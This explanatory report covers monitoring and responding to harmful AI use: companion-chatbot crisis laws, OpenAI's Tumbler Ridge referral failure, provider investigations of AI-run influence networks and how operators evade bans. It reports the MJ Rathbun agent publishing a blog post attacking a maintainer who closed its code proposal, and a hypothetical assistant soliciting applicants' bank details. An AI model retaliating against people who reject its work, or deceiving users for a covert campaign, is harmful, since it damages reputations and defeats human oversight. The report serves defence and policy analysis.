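The family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, says a chatbot played a role in his death and has sued OpenAI. Just Security credits the case with shaping how American lawmakers think about companion chatbots. *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on American policy, names the suit alongside *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case against another chatbot company.

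The family's account is an allegation. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a court had combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding but had not yet assigned a judge. The company asked people to reserve judgment because the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. To find that a company missed a warning, a court would need to know what its system flagged and when, what the chatbot replied, and what the company's own procedure required next. Most of that evidence is in the company's logs.

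The facts of another missed warning are less disputed because OpenAI has confirmed them. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account for possible violence (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. They banned the account but did not tell the police.

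O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning, the threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. DW reports that Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police.

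Automatic detection and the handover to human reviewers both worked here, but the last step, the rule for deciding whom to tell, failed. The ban also didn't stop the suspect from using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system to catch people who return after a ban, but it discovered a second account only after the police had made the suspect's name public.

This case doesn't show whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Judging the new criteria would also require knowing how many similar accounts belong to people who never hurt anybody, a number O'Leary's letter doesn't include.

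### Three laws compared

California, New York and China require companion services to respond to users in danger. The table is based on California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

| | California | New York | China |
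|---|---|---|---|
| In danger, what must the service detect? | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same | Extreme emotions, threats to life or health, and serious financial loss |
| What must it then do? | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service | Calm the user and encourage her to seek help; in the gravest cases, step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
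| What must it disclose? | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled | That it is not human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | That it is an AI, with a further prominent reminder if the user seems dependent |
| What protects children? | For known minors, an AI notice, a break reminder every three hours and limits on sexual content | No separate duty | A duty to identify minors, no virtual partners or relatives, and parental consent under 14 |
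| What must it report? | From July 2027, a yearly count of crisis referrals and a description of its protocols | Nothing | A safety assessment, at launch and after major changes or growth |
| What if it breaks the rules? | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone is harmed, and an order to stop the service |

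New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (State of New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025)) and China's rules on 15 July 2026. Only China's rules deal with dependence in adults. They bar services from inducing dependence by catering excessively to users, and from making it a design goal. They also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. This reminder applies to all users, according to the full text in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation, although Latham & Watkins describes it as a measure for users who seem dependent.

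California's report could make a service look safer because it detects fewer crises. Suppose two services each have 1,000 users in crisis, and one refers 900 of them while the other notices only 300. The second would report the lower number. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill also required independent audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself had brought up suicide, but the final law includes neither. It requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't specify which ones.

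California's duty to protect children applies only to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) leaves that condition out of its summary, but it matters because an operator that never estimates ages will know of fewer children. New York's law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm, as Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out, so the widower's question about his dog might not count as one.

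China's rules are the most demanding of the three but leave much for the services to decide. The safety assessment must cover how a service identifies users in crisis, but Just Security notes that dependence has no separate category. It is also unclear what counts as sustained emotional interaction. All three laws exclude ordinary customer service, so they would probably not cover the shopping assistant, even if a lonely customer talked to it every night.

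### Whether to intervene

The case for stepping in is strongest when nobody else knows about the user's distress. The widower may have told only the chatbot, and if the alarm is false, reading a crisis number takes him a few seconds. Alerts to other people are harder to justify. A wrong alert may frighten a relative, reveal something the user wanted to keep private, or reach a parent who is the cause of the distress, and a mistaken police visit could be even worse.

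The earlier formula gives each response its own threshold. If giving someone a crisis number needlessly does a thousandth of the harm of missing a crisis, the chatbot should give the number whenever the probability of a crisis is above 0.1%. If wrongly alerting a relative does a quarter of the harm of missing a crisis, the threshold for an alert is 20%. People will disagree about these ratios, but any threshold an operator sets implies a ratio, which the operator should be able to defend.

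OpenAI's Trusted Contact limits the intrusion. The user picks the contact, is told that an alert may be sent, and can withdraw at any time, and the contact never sees the chat. OpenAI concedes that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is going through. The feature protects only people who signed up before the crisis, and people with nobody to name can't sign up. China's approach reaches more people because services must ask for a guardian or emergency contact at registration, but it gives adults less say over whether anyone is told.

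Users who expect to be reported may stop confiding. Just Security cites a study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 91.7% of them found it helpful. That is weak evidence that the advice worked, but a teenager who hides her distress from the chatbot because she fears it will alert her parents also loses the chance of being referred to help. Users can also move to a service that monitors them less. When the largest Chinese apps closed their personas, smaller apps kept running.

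An operator can test how its own users react to a crisis message by randomly showing them one of two wordings, both with the helpline number, and comparing how many people call and how many abandon the conversation. If one wording makes people leave without calling, the operator should drop it, even if the operator's classifier has excellent recall.

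## Responding to an alarm

When an alarm goes off, the person on duty has to stop the harm without destroying the evidence or punishing somebody innocent. Suppose the letting agency's monitor raises an alarm because the agency's assistant has asked three applicants for bank details. The agency could work through eight steps.

1. *Save the evidence.* Copy the conversations, the instructions in force, the agent's memory and the model version before anyone edits them. A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets the agency show later that nobody has altered the copy.
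2. *Confirm by a second method.* Use a source other than the one that raised the alarm. The agency can ask its staff whether anyone approved the requests.
3. *Judge severity.* Count the people affected, and estimate how much each could lose, whether the harm is continuing and whether anyone can undo it.
4. *Limit the agent.* Choose the mildest measure that stops the harm. Here, software could block requests for bank details and leave viewings alone.
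5. *Trace the operator.* The agency runs this agent itself, so it only has to find out who or what changed the agent's behaviour. A platform would start with log-in and payment records, then give the model provider exact times and texts to search for.
6. *Tell those affected.* Explain what happened, what they may have disclosed and what to do now, such as calling their bank.
7. *Report.* Inform the authorities that the law names, and any company that could stop the same agent elsewhere.
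8. *Correct the monitor.* Record whether the alarm was true, add the case to the tests, and search old logs for similar ones.

An operator should limit the agent before investigating if waiting is expensive. Suppose an agency receives an alarm about its assistant. If the alarm is true, one applicant an hour gives the assistant bank details and loses £200 on average. With a 25% chance that the alarm is true, each hour of waiting costs applicants £50 on average. If pausing the assistant costs £25 an hour in lost enquiries, the agency should pause it before investigating. Pausing preserves the evidence as long as nobody deletes the agent or resets its memory.

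Acting quickly can also make a hidden network harder to expose. If a platform suspends the first car-park account it finds, the operator can change the other thirty-nine. Waiting a few days may expose the whole group, but residents will keep reading the complaints, and the council may vote in the meantime.

User reports need confirming as much as automatic alarms do, because people may file them to silence an opponent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. One tactic described in them was filing abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts.

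Warning people is hardest when the agent is impersonating a real person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an agent that read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts. Those contacts couldn't be sure whether a warning on Telegram came from him or the agent, so they would need to hear from him another way.

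### What each measure costs if the alarm was false

| Measure | What it limits | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the account down | Bursts of messages | Someone has to wait, perhaps during an urgent conversation |
| Block one kind of action | Payments, or requests for bank details | A legitimate task fails until a person steps in |
| Label the account | Readers' trust | Readers discount an honest person's words, and may remember the accusation after the label has gone |
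| Stop recommending its posts | The size of its audience | The author loses readers and may never find out why |
| Suspend it for a time | All its activity on one platform | A person loses contacts or income, and a campaign group may lose its voice on the day of a protest |
| Close the operator's account with a model provider | All text from that provider | Every customer who relies on the operator's agents loses service |

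Even the mildest measure does some harm when a platform applies it widely. In the earlier example of a million accounts, slowing down all 58,500 flagged accounts would inconvenience 49,500 innocent people. Any temporary measure should expire automatically, because an overworked team may forget to lift it.

### How model providers investigate

A provider may discover a campaign before its first post appears, because operators use AI to plan campaigns and write the material. Once the material is published, Anthropic's investigators rely on public posts, data from other companies and press reports.

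In 2025 Anthropic banned the operator of a commercial influence service. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the service ran over 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote replies for the accounts and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts promoted moderate political views that supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests, according to The Hacker News (2025).

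Anthropic says it investigated this and other cases with Clio, classifiers and *hierarchical summarisation*, in which a model summarises each conversation and then summarises the summaries. In its summary of the influence case, Anthropic doesn't say which method revealed the operation or how investigators linked the accounts. Since the operator used Claude to direct all the personas, Anthropic's records may have shown a connection that neither social network could see.

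The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The number of accounts doesn't measure whether opinions changed. Anthropic found the clients' messages consistent with state campaigns but could not confirm that any state was involved.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives more detail on how its investigation developed. The first clue was a set of AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

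OpenAI linked the accounts partly through its users' requests. One user wrote posts for both the institute and a German-language Telegram channel. Another made logos for a dozen channels, including that one, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of their activity. Some of the channels also shared the institute's posts.

Most of the social media posts had few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to a few people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

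Evidence is weaker when investigators have only public posts to work from. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) connects a second group of X accounts to a campaign that had used ChatGPT, although the second group apparently had not. Accounts in the second group had reposted the campaign's material, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

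X appears to have suspended those accounts independently, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But OpenAI was investigating attacks on its own interests, so outside researchers should check such findings. The second group had falsely accused the company of exposing users' data, and another campaign in the report criticised AI data centres. A fake account can also make a valid argument, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data-centre campaign exploited existing public concerns about energy prices.

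### How investigators measure reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the *Breakout Scale*, which grades a campaign's spread from Category One, a single community on one platform, to Category Six. OpenAI put the X campaign in Category One and the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three, which it describes as activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. Anthropic also put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three, but found no evidence that its content had reached an audience beyond the channels that carried it. Campaigns in the same category can therefore differ in how much evidence there is that they reached people. The scale also doesn't measure whether a campaign changed anyone's mind.

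Operators' own figures are even less reliable. Anthropic found a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. Its dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one official, but the numbers came from the operator's software and Anthropic could not verify them.

A post's text alone doesn't predict its reach. OpenAI reports that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because the accounts that posted them differed in popularity. When judging severity, a reviewer should therefore check who has posted or shared a message as well as what it says.

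### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to Matplotlib's code. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, describes the proposal as clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed it, and the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

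In this case, the target raised the alarm. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had experimented with similar agents, recognised the author as one, and spent hours that day drafting a public reply. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be as well prepared. An Ars Technica reporter covering the story then used AI and attributed invented quotations to him.

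Shambaugh also collected the account's public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but a person could still have sent it an instruction.

The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. By this account, the agent ran on OpenClaw with little supervision, and the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no provider could see everything the agent did. The instructions that the operator shared included directions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none to attack anyone.

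Much of this remains unconfirmed. The operator showed control of the agent's blog by posting there, but gave no name. Shambaugh had no log of private messages and no history of the instructions, and The Shamblog calls the operator unverifiable. Shambaugh, who was well informed but also the target of the attack, put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had posed as an AI.

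Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh suggested a way for an owner to prove control without giving a name. The owner would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This could prove who controls an account now, but not what they told the agent earlier. Shambaugh later asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep its now-inactive account as a public record. He also found clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt.

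### Appeals and reversal rates

People can appeal only if they know what a platform has done to them and why. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict an account. Platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision and may not resolve them using automation alone. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions don't bind the platform.

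Platforms also need to handle appeals quickly, as the No Kings suspension showed. They should review an appeal ahead of others when delay would make it pointless.

The Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, but readers can learn little about people mistaken for AI agents from a total that covers all kinds of content. OpenAI's June and August reports on influence campaigns give no figures for appeals or reversals, so readers can't tell how often the company banned someone by mistake.

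A reversal rate can mislead even when it concerns the right accounts. Suppose the platform with a million accounts suspends all 58,500 that its detector flags. A tenth of the 49,500 innocent people appeal, and so do the operators of a tenth of the 9,000 hidden agents. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 4,950 of 5,850 suspensions, or 85%. If the operators use software to appeal for all 9,000 agents, the rate falls to 35%. The detector has made the same errors in both cases, and 44,550 innocent people remain suspended. The platform should therefore also review a random sample of suspensions that nobody has appealed.

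### When the operator comes back

A banned operator may open another account. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, returned. In their work reports, the operators of the data-centre campaign discussed creating backup accounts.

If a platform takes D days to find each account and the operator takes R days to replace it, the operator is active for this share of the time:

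D / (D + R).

| Days to find an account | Days to replace it | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 14 | 20 | 41% |
| 2 | 20 | 9% |

A platform can lengthen R by restricting what new accounts may do, though this also burdens honest newcomers. An operator can shorten R by preparing accounts in advance. The Malaysian platform gave each of its roughly 1,000 fake accounts a period of ordinary-looking activity before using it, so a replacement might be ready at once.

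Providers therefore look for habits that operators keep when they change accounts. The Bangladeshi operator's program requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts at a time. A Kenyan operator asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time, but also used the same procedure to advertise shops. A detector based on that habit could therefore also flag ordinary marketing agencies.

Even a ban that works perfectly only keeps a user off one provider's services. ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but status reports the user later uploaded suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

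### Duties to report incidents

No single law requires companies to report every harmful social agent. The duties depend on who the company is and what has happened.

| Law | Who reports, and when | What it means for social agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, normally within 15 days of learning of a serious incident | Can cover systems meant to influence elections or referendums, but not most chatbots |
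| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, without undue delay after a serious incident | Can cover a death or serious injury to which a model contributed |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services, promptly after they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Can cover threats of violence |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, within 15 days of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Mainly covers catastrophic risks and loss of control that injures people |
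| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the data, within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Can cover an assistant that sends one applicant's salary slip to another |

Under the AI Act, serious incidents include serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and death or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which limits the practical effect of Article 73 for now.

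The car-park campaign would probably trigger none of these duties, because a council vote is not an election or a referendum and the complaints threaten nobody's life. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risk of inauthentic use of their services, but it does not require them to report each campaign. The attack on Shambaugh would also fall outside the California law, since damage to a reputation is not a critical safety incident.

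### What voluntary databases hold

Public databases record some cases that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page summarises Shambaugh's account, says nobody had identified the operator or the underlying model, and lists the agent itself as the deployer. Someone investigating a similar attack could find the earlier case there.

The number of entries in the AI Incident Database doesn't measure how common such harm is, because entries differ widely in scope. *Incident 1054* covers the influence service that Anthropic reported in 2025 along with password attacks, recruitment fraud and malware, while the Rathbun case concerns one agent's blog post. The database is also built from public reports, so it misses harm that victims never noticed and incidents that companies kept private.

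### Why companies share little

Sharing tips between organisations can help them find operators. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to its own service. Anthropic also found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic with the help of a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Still, Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly called for guidance on monitoring incidents, and they list organisational incentives and culture among the obstacles to monitoring in general.

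Companies have understandable reasons not to share information about an alarm. Their logs contain personal data, and details of a detector help operators evade it. Admitting that an agent caused harm may lead to a lawsuit. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one platform sends a name to five others without the evidence, an innocent person may have to appeal to all six.

Companies can share technical details without handing over conversations. For example, Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to one operator because they all used the same hosting set-up. Another company could search its own records for that set-up, but should confirm any match before acting on it.

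Platforms also have a financial reason not to look too hard for fake accounts. These accounts post, follow and view, which raises the activity figures that platforms show to advertisers and investors. If 1% of a platform's accounts were hidden agents that posted 20 times a day, and everyone else posted twice, removing the agents would reduce the number of posts by 9%. Operators can also sell inflated figures directly. Anthropic saw a request for the Malaysian platform to generate a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

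Advertisers have the opposite interest, since fake viewers buy nothing. Real users may also leave a service full of fake accounts. A platform can reduce the conflict by publishing its activity figures with and without suspected fake accounts and letting an outside auditor check a sample. It should also not give growth targets to the people who decide which accounts to remove.
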